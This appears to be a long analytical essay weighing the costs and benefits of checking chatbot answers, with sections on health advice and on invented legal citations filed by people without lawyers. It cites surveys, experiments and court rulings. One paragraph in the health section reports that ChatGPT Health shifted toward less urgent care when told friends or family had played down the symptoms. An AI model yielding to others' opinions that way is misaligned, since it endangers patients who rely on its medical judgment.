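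An allowance of 1% for false corrections may be too low. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues compared participants' verdicts with their own on a few selected claims. Participants accepted 42 of 45 true claims and wrongly rejected or doubted the other three (7%). They caught only 15 of 29 misleading claims. If people checked chatbot answers with the same success, and every doubt about a right answer led them to a wrong one, checking would do more good than harm only when more than about 11% of answers were wrong. The numbers are small, though, and most of the mistakes concerned a single claim that drew an unjustified conclusion from a true statistic. People who doubt a right answer also don't always replace it. Still, participants rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average, so they had little idea of how often they were wrong.

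The most discouraging evidence about searching comes from the false-news experiments that Yazan and colleagues cite, in which looking a story up made people more likely to believe it. In one experiment, described by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 1,010 people judged the same false or misleading article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to calling it false.

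Someone who has just accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot is in the same position as those believers. If the chance of correcting a harmful error were 5.8% instead of 70%, the loss in the 2% example would have to exceed 43 hours for checking to be worthwhile, even with no false corrections.

In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues also recorded what people found. Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people to whom Google returned low-quality pages. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and searching for those phrases brings up other sites that repeat the story. Searching three to six months later still increased belief in the same articles.

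The evidence on searching is mixed. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching the internet. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments found that searching increased belief in false stories about COVID-19, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. The quality of the pages people find is a more likely explanation. If so, a shopper looking up a return policy should do much better than someone checking viral news, because the shop publishes the answer and few people have a reason to publish a false one.

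### A minute a day for every user

Herley evaluated security advice by adding up the effort of everyone who follows it. If a chatbot user checks answers for a minute a day, that takes 365 minutes a year, or about six hours. For 100 million users, the total is about 608 million hours, roughly a year's work for 300,000 full-time employees. The advice saves more time than it takes only if checking prevents an average of more than six hours of harm per user per year, after subtracting the harm from false corrections. For users who value an hour at $20, that is about $122 each per year.

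A minute a day allows only about 122 three-minute checks a year, or one every three days. If each answer had a 2% chance of containing a harmful error and each check had a 70% chance of correcting it, those checks would prevent fewer than two harmful errors a year. If the harm fell on only one user in a hundred, checking would have to save each of those users 608 hours, about 15 weeks of full-time work, to make up for the time all hundred spent checking that year.

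Nobody knows whether the real harm is anywhere near six hours. Herley had an estimate of how many people fell victim to phishing, but there appears to be no such estimate for chatbots. Researchers have not counted how many users lose time or money each year because of a wrong everyday answer, or measured how much they lose. They also don't know what share of wrong answers users act on, or how much harm existing checks already prevent. Knowing the error rate would not fill these gaps, because a wrong answer does no harm unless someone acts on it.

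User complaints can't reveal all the losses from wrong answers, because users can flag only the errors they notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model performs in cases that users had flagged. But a shopper whom a chatbot wrongly tells that opened headphones can't be returned will probably keep them and never find out that a refund was available. To measure such losses, researchers would have to collect a sample of people's real questions, check the answers themselves, and ask each person a few weeks later what they did.

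### How far the comparison with phishing holds

Wrong answers from chatbots are far more common than successful phishing attacks. Someone who asks ten questions a day and gets a wrong answer 2% of the time receives 73 wrong answers a year. By the estimate Herley used, the average user would fall for a phishing attack about once in 270 years. Based on frequency alone, checking chatbot answers looks much more worthwhile than inspecting web addresses.

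But every phishing victim in Herley's calculation lost something, if only the time to sort out the account, while most wrong answers probably do the user no harm. Even on voting procedures, where details matter, more than half of the wrong answers Gardner reports would not have misled a voter. If one wrong answer in 50 led to a loss, the 73 wrong answers would cause about one and a half losses a year, many of them small.

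Chatbot users also know more about the stakes than Herley's users did. They choose the question and usually know whether they are settling an argument or about to book a flight, so they can skip most checks at little risk. This was much harder for Herley's users, because fraudsters choose when to send phishing emails and make them look routine, so recipients cannot save their attention for the dangerous ones.

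Checking an answer can also be more conclusive. Fraudsters design their websites to pass inspection, but usually nobody has designed a chatbot's mistake to do so. If a chatbot gets a shop's return policy wrong, its answer will plainly contradict the policy on the shop's website. When such a reliable source exists, *s* can be much higher for a chatbot answer than it was for a web address.

Herley's argument therefore also applies to the advice to check every AI answer. Some answers are still worth checking, because they have a fair chance of being wrong, an error would cause a large loss, and checking them is easy.

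### Choosing which answers to check

Suppose a user asks 100 questions. For ten of them, each wrong answer would waste ten hours of the user's time, and for the other 90, each would waste five minutes. As before, each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a three-minute check corrects 70% of errors. To keep the example simple, assume that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

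A user who never checks can expect to lose 129 minutes to errors. A user who checks all 100 answers spends 300 minutes checking and can still expect to lose 39 minutes to errors that the checks miss. Checking only the ten important answers reduces the expected total, including checking time, to 75 minutes. Checking ten answers at random brings it to 150 minutes, more than never checking, so selective checking saves time only if the user chooses the right answers to check.

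People do try to choose which facts to check. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks they had already planned to do. The participants weighed the effort of checking against the value of the information, and six of them noticed inaccuracies but let them pass. One saw that a summary of a paper named a slightly different version of an AI model than the paper did, and decided it did not matter. The same person took more care over where the paper's data came from, because that was the point of the task. Several others put off checking information until they were ready to use it in their own writing. This is efficient because by then they know which facts they will rely on and can ignore the rest.

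Participants were less good at judging which answers might be wrong. Their doubts usually arose when an answer clashed with something they already knew. When they asked for summaries, they checked some claims about papers they had read, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant admitted accepting information on an unfamiliar subject if it sounded plausible. These reactions are sensible given the evidence people have, but they leave users most exposed to errors on the subjects they know least about.

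Other signals also misled participants. Properly formatted academic references reassured one participant, who had not yet checked whether the papers existed or supported the claims. Another doubted a quotation, found it in the source, and did not check the next two. One successful check is weak evidence about the next answer, and Kelly and colleagues' consistency test shows that even the best models can get one question right and a close variant wrong.

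An easy question does not guarantee a right answer either. The models that fail at counting mugs can solve advanced mathematical problems, so a person cannot judge a chatbot's reliability by how simple a human expert would find the question. Reliability also varies by service, but a voter who read one answer from Claude and another from ChatGPT could not have told from them that one service was wrong about three times as often on such questions.

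Users can sometimes tell from the question alone that *p* may be higher. Full Fact's results suggest taking extra care with rules that have changed recently or that differ from place to place. Users can also consider the stakes, and check before paying for something they cannot cancel or when an error could make them miss a fixed deadline. They will still fail to check some important answers, because recognising the stakes can require the knowledge they were asking for. A traveller who has never heard of passport validity rules will not think to check an answer that does not mention the expiry date.

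## Health questions

A wrong answer from a chatbot can do more harm in health than in almost any other everyday subject. In the checking rule, *H* can include disability or death. A proper check may mean seeing a doctor, so *c* can include a fee, a morning off work and a long wait for an appointment.

### Who asks, and who then sees a doctor

About a quarter to a third of American adults use AI for health information. Gallup and the non-profit West Health found 25% in a survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found 32% in a poll of 1,343 adults in February and March. Pew found 34% in a survey of 3,488 adults in June (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

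Speed is the most common motive for asking AI about health. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health called quick advice a major reason, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A quarter of all adults in Pew's survey used chatbots to diagnose symptoms. PBS (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan, asking ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor.

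KFF also found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, only 42% followed up with a professional. Adults under 30 were the least likely to follow up. Of all adults in that group, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so nearly six in ten of the young users did not see a provider afterward.

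Many people who don't see a doctor after asking AI about their health have no need to. Someone who asks what a cholesterol reading means, for example, may be satisfied with the answer. Those who do see a doctor may have booked the appointment before asking. More worryingly, in the Gallup survey, 14% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days said its advice had led them to skip a visit. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary, but the survey cannot show how many.

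In the same group, 11% said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. This figure doesn't measure how often AI advice caused harm, because people who recognised advice as unsafe were probably the least likely to follow it, and the figure leaves out anyone who mistook dangerous advice for good advice.

### What happened when people consulted a chatbot about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports the most thorough test of lay users, a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.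 Four other doctors had drawn up lists of the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

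When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well on the level of care. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

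The fall from 95% to under 35%, which attracted most of the attention, concerns diagnosis. A patient's safety depends more on choosing the right level of care, and the models did poorly at this even when tested without human users. If every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would still have chosen wrongly.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some diagnoses were lost before the user had anything to accept or reject. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later.

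Participants left out many of the correct conditions that the models suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first person to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care.

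Real patients might do better or worse than these participants. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without rereading a scenario, and has a stronger reason to persist than a payment of £2.25. But they may be too frightened or unwell to write a careful message.

### What newer models change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a Chinese trial that compared the DeepSeek chatbot with search engines and aimed to recruit 6,360 laypeople. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

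A chatbot can recover some of what users leave out by asking follow-up questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations but could not ask questions of their own.

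This experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an old model. It measured accuracy only for people who reported a diagnosis from a professional, so it provides little evidence about those who never saw one. It also scored the chatbot's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded. Even if a chatbot interviews users well and gives them a good list, they could still choose the wrong item from it.

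Models from 2026 still tend to give advice before asking questions. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent vague, misspelled messages to models chosen to approximate the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model suggested self-care or home treatment before learning more about the patient. One scripted patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and disclosed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a potentially fatal combination. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

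A short instruction to ask questions first removed this early advice from all 12 conversations, so the models could wait. Even without the instruction, they usually objected when the patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep. But there were only four scenarios, and the patients were scripts that revealed the key facts on schedule. A real patient might have read the advice about bland food and closed the app before revealing them.

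According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School told TechTarget that chatbots are "least safe at the clinical extremes" (*First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*). However, these were written cases, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way such tests pose their questions causes some of the failures.

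### Mistakes that looking up the answer would miss

Suppose the person whom GPT-4o advised to lie in a dark room had followed the usual advice and checked the answer. They would have read on a reliable medical website that a dark room helps with a migraine. The check would have succeeded in the narrow sense that the answer agreed with an independent source, but the person would still have had bleeding around the brain, and might even have felt safer for having checked.

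The answer in this case did not fit the patient. The user had omitted a fact without knowing that it mattered, and no page about migraines would have prompted them to supply it. For errors of this kind, *s* is close to zero when the user checks by looking up a statement. Searching for the symptoms instead may work a little better. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) had 5,000 American adults judge written cases before and after an internet search. Their diagnoses improved slightly, but their decisions about how urgently to seek care did not.

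Looking things up works much better for general facts. A packet leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, a pharmacist can say whether two medicines are safe to take together, and either check takes a few minutes. A search would also have shown that the claim about ginger and cancer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false.

A doctor's check is different because the doctor starts the interview again. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The doctor can also examine the patient and order tests. These steps make *s* much higher, but they are also why the check costs so much.

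Users can get part of this benefit for free by asking the chatbot to question them before it gives advice and to say which additional symptoms would make the problem urgent. This addresses a cause of error that checking the reply does not, although it does not verify the answer.

### A mild rash and a sudden chest pain

The checking rule gives very different results for two people deciding whether to see a doctor. One has a mild, itchy rash, and the chatbot has suggested a reaction to a new soap. The other has sudden chest pain, and the chatbot has suggested a strained muscle. The numbers below are illustrative.

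| | Mild rash | Sudden chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (*p*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a doctor corrects it (*s*) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided (*H*) | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected benefit of the visit (*p* × *s* × *H*) | $4.50 | $4,500 |
| Cost of the visit (*c*) | $140 | $2,000 |

A wrong answer about the rash would probably lead to a few more uncomfortable weeks and a stronger cream, and the visit costs about 30 times its expected benefit. Spending three minutes on a health service's page about rashes might still be worthwhile. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $1, and if the reading caught 30% of harmful errors, its expected benefit would be $1.50.

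For the chest pain, the loss assumes that a delay in treating a heart attack raises the risk of death by ten percentage points, and that a life is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use. The chatbot is less likely to be wrong than it was about the rash, and the visit costs 14 times as much, yet the visit is clearly worth making. It remains so as long as

$$p > \frac{c}{s \times H} = \frac{2{,}000}{0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0022$$

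or about one chance in 450.

A chatbot would have great difficulty bringing the risk below one in 450 for a typical older patient, however well it reasoned. Hospital doctors rule out heart attacks with heart tracings and blood tests, while a chatbot has only the patient's description. For a healthy 25-year-old whose chest hurts only when pressed, the risk may already be below that level.

Doctors also sometimes wrongly correct an AI answer that was right. A visit about a harmless rash can lead to a needless test or a drug with side effects, which further weakens the case for the visit. This risk is very small compared with the risk of leaving a possible heart attack unchecked.

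### The same check at different prices

The difficulty of seeing a doctor varies far more between people than the difficulty of opening a shop's website. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 said they turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Across all incomes, 14% said they could not pay and another 16% said they could not get access to a provider. HealthDay (2026) reports from the same survey that 27% did not want to pay.

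Reasons for using AI also vary by age. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or over.

Pew found that people with high incomes and degrees were more likely to use chatbots for health. But people with low incomes who use them are more likely to do so because they can't afford a doctor, which leaves them with no good way to check the chatbot's answers.

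Suppose two people have had the same cough for three weeks, and a chatbot has told both that it is a virus and will pass. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that this is harmfully wrong, that a doctor would correct the error 90% of the time, and that an uncorrected error would cost either person $10,000 in health, pay and bills. The expected benefit of a visit is therefore $180. One person has good insurance and paid sick leave, so the visit costs $30. The other would pay a $200 fee and lose $70 in wages, for a total of $270.

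Under the checking rule, the first person should see a doctor and the second should not. If both follow the rule, the first person has an expected loss of $50, including the fee and the errors the doctor misses. The second person has an expected loss of $200, four times as much, despite making a sensible decision.

Checks that take less time or money would help the second person more than a better-worded notice would. If a call to a free telephone line such as Britain's NHS 111 took half an hour and caught half of the harmful errors, it would have an expected benefit of $100 and use about $10 worth of time.

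### Whether a layperson can tell the two apart

Many people ask a chatbot about a health problem because they don't know how serious it is. In KFF's poll, 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. These people may need to check the AI's answer, but they use that same answer to decide whether checking is necessary.

People can probably recognise the obvious cases, such as chest pain. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, chest pain was the only scenario in which all three models began with emergency warnings and questions. The models did worse when the opening message sounded harmless, as with a sore leg that turned out to suggest a blood clot. A layperson reading the same message would probably also have thought of a pulled muscle.

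For less obvious cases the evidence is discouraging, and studies conflict on whether the errors lean towards too little care or too much. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, only 43% of responses gave the right level of care, and participants leaned towards too little, though they were more confident when they were right. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, 2,274 walk-in emergency patients used an app to assess themselves. The app classed 83.6% of them as urgent, while professionals using the same system classed 54.4% as urgent. These patients had already decided that they needed a hospital, which may explain some of the difference.

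Reading the chatbot's answer more carefully may not help much. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five doctors rated some models' medical answers as clearly better than others, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but larger surveys are consistent with the result. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

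Other people's opinions can make a chatbot's advice worse. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health was much more likely to change its recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care, when told that friends or family had played down the symptoms, according to Hua and colleagues' summary of that study. If a patient tells the chatbot that her husband thinks her symptoms are only indigestion, the medical advice she gets may simply repeat his opinion.

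Users can partly solve this by deciding from the symptom whether to seek urgent help, before reading any answer. Health services publish short lists of danger signs, such as chest pain, sudden weakness on one side of the body, trouble breathing, or a severe headache that comes on within seconds. Someone who seeks urgent help for these signs, regardless of the chatbot's answer, doesn't need to estimate *p*. The lists don't help the vomiting patient who doesn't realise that a missed injection matters, and who would mention it only in response to a good question.

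### Injuries, benefits and the missing rate

Doctors have documented at least some injuries. In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report on a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but they suspected he had read about swapping chloride for bromide for some other purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true, and he misapplied it to his diet. Unlike the headache patient, he could have found the danger by looking up whether bromide is safe to eat. People suing chatbot companies allege further injuries.

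The reported benefits are more common and less dramatic. In the Gallup survey, 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Nobody verified these reports, and some of the avoided tests or procedures may have been needed.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that guided people through preparing for an appointment. Of those who used it and answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. Since everyone had a chatbot, the study cannot show that using one is better than preparing alone. This use suits the checking rule unusually well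 because the patient has already arranged to see a doctor, and asking about the chatbot's answer adds only a minute or two to the visit.

None of this evidence shows how many users in a million end up sicker than they would have been otherwise. One poisoned man shows that serious injury is possible, and the 22% of users who say they caught something early show that many people feel they gained. Even observed use sets only a loose limit on the rate of harm. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. No stops in 98 conversations is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%.

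There is little research on what patients do after a chatbot gives them advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that experiments on following chatbot advice mostly measured what people intended to do. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to follow people who ask chatbots about symptoms and similar people who don't, then compare their health some months later. The result would depend heavily on the comparison chosen, because a patient who can afford a doctor may be worse off relying on a chatbot, while one who can't would otherwise have searched the web or done nothing.

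## Court filings by people without a lawyer

In a lawsuit, any harm from an unchecked AI answer also falls on other people, whereas someone who skips a check on medical advice usually suffers any harm themselves. If a person without a lawyer files an argument that cites court decisions a chatbot made up, the other side and the judge both have to search for them.

### How an invented case reaches a court

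American and British courts follow earlier decisions, so written legal arguments have to cite them. A citation has a fixed pattern: the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page and a year. Language models write by predicting plausible text, and their training text is full of citations, so they can produce a correctly formatted one for almost any legal point, whether or not the case exists.

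*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court rulings by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, describes a 2025 case in which a Hawaii lawyer cited *Greenspan v. Greenspan*, with references to two series of law reports. The court found that no Hawaii case had that name and that both references belonged to other, real cases. A chatbot that searches a legal database before it answers should invent fewer cases, though it can still misdescribe a real one.

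According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026), a person can type a simple prompt and instantly receive a long brief with plausible arguments and citations. They then only have to sign and file it.

The other side's lawyers have to look up every cited case, because an argument they leave unanswered may succeed. Showing that a case doesn't exist takes longer than finding one that does, because a failed search may only mean that the citation has a typo or the database is incomplete. A careful lawyer therefore searches again by name and in other places. The judge and clerks then repeat the search. The judge may order the person to explain the citations in writing or at a hearing, and has to rule on them as well as on the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports complaints from several courts that this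 work takes time away from the case.

### Two rulings from 2026

In the Arizona case, Jeffrey Kotchka appealed a lower court's decision to accept his mother's will and put his sister, Kim Dineen, in charge of the estate. He used AI to write his brief, and six of its eight citations were defective. Some cases did not support the point he cited them for, some references led to the wrong page, and two cases did not exist.

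In their reply, Dineen's lawyers pointed out the problems. The court ordered Kotchka to testify about the citations, and he admitted he had done nothing to verify them. He had not used a public law library or read the court website's free guides for self-represented people.

The judges did not object to Kotchka's use of AI, which they thought could help people who can't afford a lawyer. They acknowledged that such people may not know chatbots invent cases, and often lack convenient access to legal databases. But they held that everyone who files a document is personally responsible for its accuracy and "may not offload their duty" to a tool. Kotchka lost the appeal because no valid authority supported his arguments. The court also awarded his sister her costs and the part of her lawyers' fees caused by the bad citations.

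A federal court in Oklahoma was gentler with Oscar Brownfield, who was suing the school district where he had been a substitute teacher and wrestling coach. He had asked the court to punish the district's lawyers for knowingly making false claims. Berman (2026) recounts in *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* that the lawyers identified eight cases in Brownfield's motion that did not exist, did not say what he claimed or, in some instances, held the opposite. Brownfield admitted that he had not checked the cases.

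The judge applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a court document, including a person without a lawyer, certifies under this rule that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Before the hearing, Brownfield had completed a two-month course on AI that cost him $1,800, and he promised not to use AI in that court again. The district's lawyers wanted $7,000, but the judge fined him $500, about the price of two hours of one lawyer's time.

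Other penalties range from nothing to sums that could ruin a small law firm. Many entries in Charlotin's database end with a warning, and an Israeli small claims court fined one person 250 shekels, about $70, for two invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges were not imposing big fines on people without lawyers. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. Lawyers can face much larger penalties. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* describes an Oregon case that the judge called a "notorious outlier".

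### A count without a denominator

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The self-represented share is therefore at most about two thirds. The split is similar in a British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The British list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

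These figures can't tell us how often AI-written filings contain invented cases. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He does not track invented citations that nobody noticed, or filings in which people used AI without trouble. To calculate an error rate, a researcher would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI and how many of those contained an invented case. For the same reason, the two-thirds share does not show that laypeople are more careless than lawyers, because laypeople may file more AI-written documents.

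Estimates of how much AI-written text reaches the courts have begun to appear. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If AI use is that common, 2,334 rulings worldwide is a fairly small number, and Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". But complaints mostly set out facts and may cite no cases at all, so these estimates are the wrong base for calculating a rate of invented citations.

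### Looking up a case and reading it

Anyone can check whether an American case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, runs a free website where users can paste in one citation at a time and go straight to the decision. If each lookup took a minute, Kotchka could have checked all eight of his citations in eight minutes. Users need to compare the names as well as the numbers, because the references in the *Greenspan* citation would have led to real but unrelated cases. No database is complete, so a failed search strongly suggests that a case doesn't exist but doesn't prove it.

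Judging whether a case supports an argument is much harder than looking up whether the case exists. The reader has to separate what the court decided from the arguments it only described, then work out whether the facts are similar enough for the decision to apply. They also need to know whether a later court has overturned it. The established services that track this require a paid subscription, although Free Law Project is building a free one. In the Arizona brief, a lookup would have exposed the two invented cases but not the misuse of real ones.

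Even lawyers and judges can miss a misused case, because they may recognise the name of a real case and assume that the filing describes it accurately, according to a ruling quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In that lawsuit, ChatGPT's summaries of real decisions sounded plausible but significantly overstated what the courts had held. If chatbots stop inventing cases, more of the remaining errors will be of this kind, and a quick check that a case exists will catch fewer of them.

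### How laypeople check legal advice

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems between January 2023 and January 2026. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a document, such as a court filing or a letter to a landlord.

Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned an independent check, which the researchers defined as consulting another AI model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. The most common method was comparing models, which fifteen people (9.8%) did. One described making the models "argue with each other". This may expose a made-up case, because a second model is unlikely to produce the same one unprompted, but it is less useful when both models have a legal rule wrong. Apart from those who compared models, very few people reported looking at the law itself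 or asking someone qualified.

In 30 of the discussions (19.6%), people asked Reddit to assess the AI's advice before they acted on it. In legal forums, 66% of the replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI. But posts in legal forums averaged only 2.5 replies, while those in AI forums averaged 38.4, most of them on a few popular posts. A stranger's reply is at least independent of the chatbot, though the person asking may be unable to tell whether the stranger knows any law.

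The true rate of checking is probably higher than 17.3%, because people may check without mentioning it. Reddit users who write about their legal problems are also not typical of people in court. Among posts that reported a clear outcome, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to one. That ratio probably reflects who chooses to post more than the quality of the advice. Still, 13.1% of the posts described false or incorrect law or citations. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to the defendant because the chatbot had invented the court's address.

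### When other people pay for the mistake

Herley's defence of people who ignore security advice is strongest when a precaution protects the person who takes it. It applies less well to invented citations, because the person who files one saves a few minutes by not checking it, and someone else then spends hours dealing with it.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a brief with eight citations has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and looking them all up would catch it nine times in ten. The lookup takes eight minutes, worth $2.67 at $20 an hour. A user who expects nothing worse than a warning, and would pay $20 to avoid one, gains only $1.80 from the lookup on average. By the checking rule, skipping it makes sense for them. But an invented case also costs the other side two hours of a lawyer's time, or $500 at the rate in Brownfield's case. With that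 included, the expected benefit is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (20 + 500) = \$46.80$$

or more than 17 times the cost, before counting any of the court's time.

Reading all eight decisions is harder to justify. At half an hour each, they would take four hours of the reader's time, worth $80. If there were a 30% chance that the brief seriously misdescribed a case, and a layperson had a 50% chance of noticing, the expected benefit to everyone would be $78. The result depends heavily on the reader's skill, and most people representing themselves have little.

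Third-party harm is the strongest reply to the view that skipping checks is rational. Skipping the lookup may well serve the person who skips it, but their interest is the wrong measure when the mistake harms a relative or former employer. Such harm can also occur outside court. Owens and colleagues describe a landlord who waived a fee minutes after receiving a legal-sounding letter that cited the relevant law. A letter that cited the law incorrectly might have worked just as well, with no judge to correct it.

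AI also saves other people some work. *From Process to Evidence* notes that it can make an otherwise incoherent filing legible, and Vera Scanlon, a federal judge in New York, said at a conference that she had seen better pleadings from people without lawyers. She had also reviewed a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that did not exist. The time saved by clearer documents has to be weighed against the time spent on additional ones. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that, excluding prisoners, 89 federal districts had 62% more self-represented civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase, and many of the new cases may have deserved a hearing.

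### Whether sanctions change behaviour

A fine or fee award makes the user pay for some of the harm, so in principle it should make the lookup worthwhile for them too, but only if they know about the penalty before they file.

Some people keep filing false or misleading material even after a warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces a ruling against a woman suing Cook County, Illinois. One of her briefs contained at least 17 invented cases, quotations or statements of law and fact, but the judge did not penalize her for it. When a later motion contained more, the judge fined her $5,000. In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan told a self-represented defendant in August to verify his citations. By December, the judge was dealing with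 a "pattern" of misleading filings. These cases cannot show that warnings usually fail, because people who heed a warning do not prompt a second ruling.

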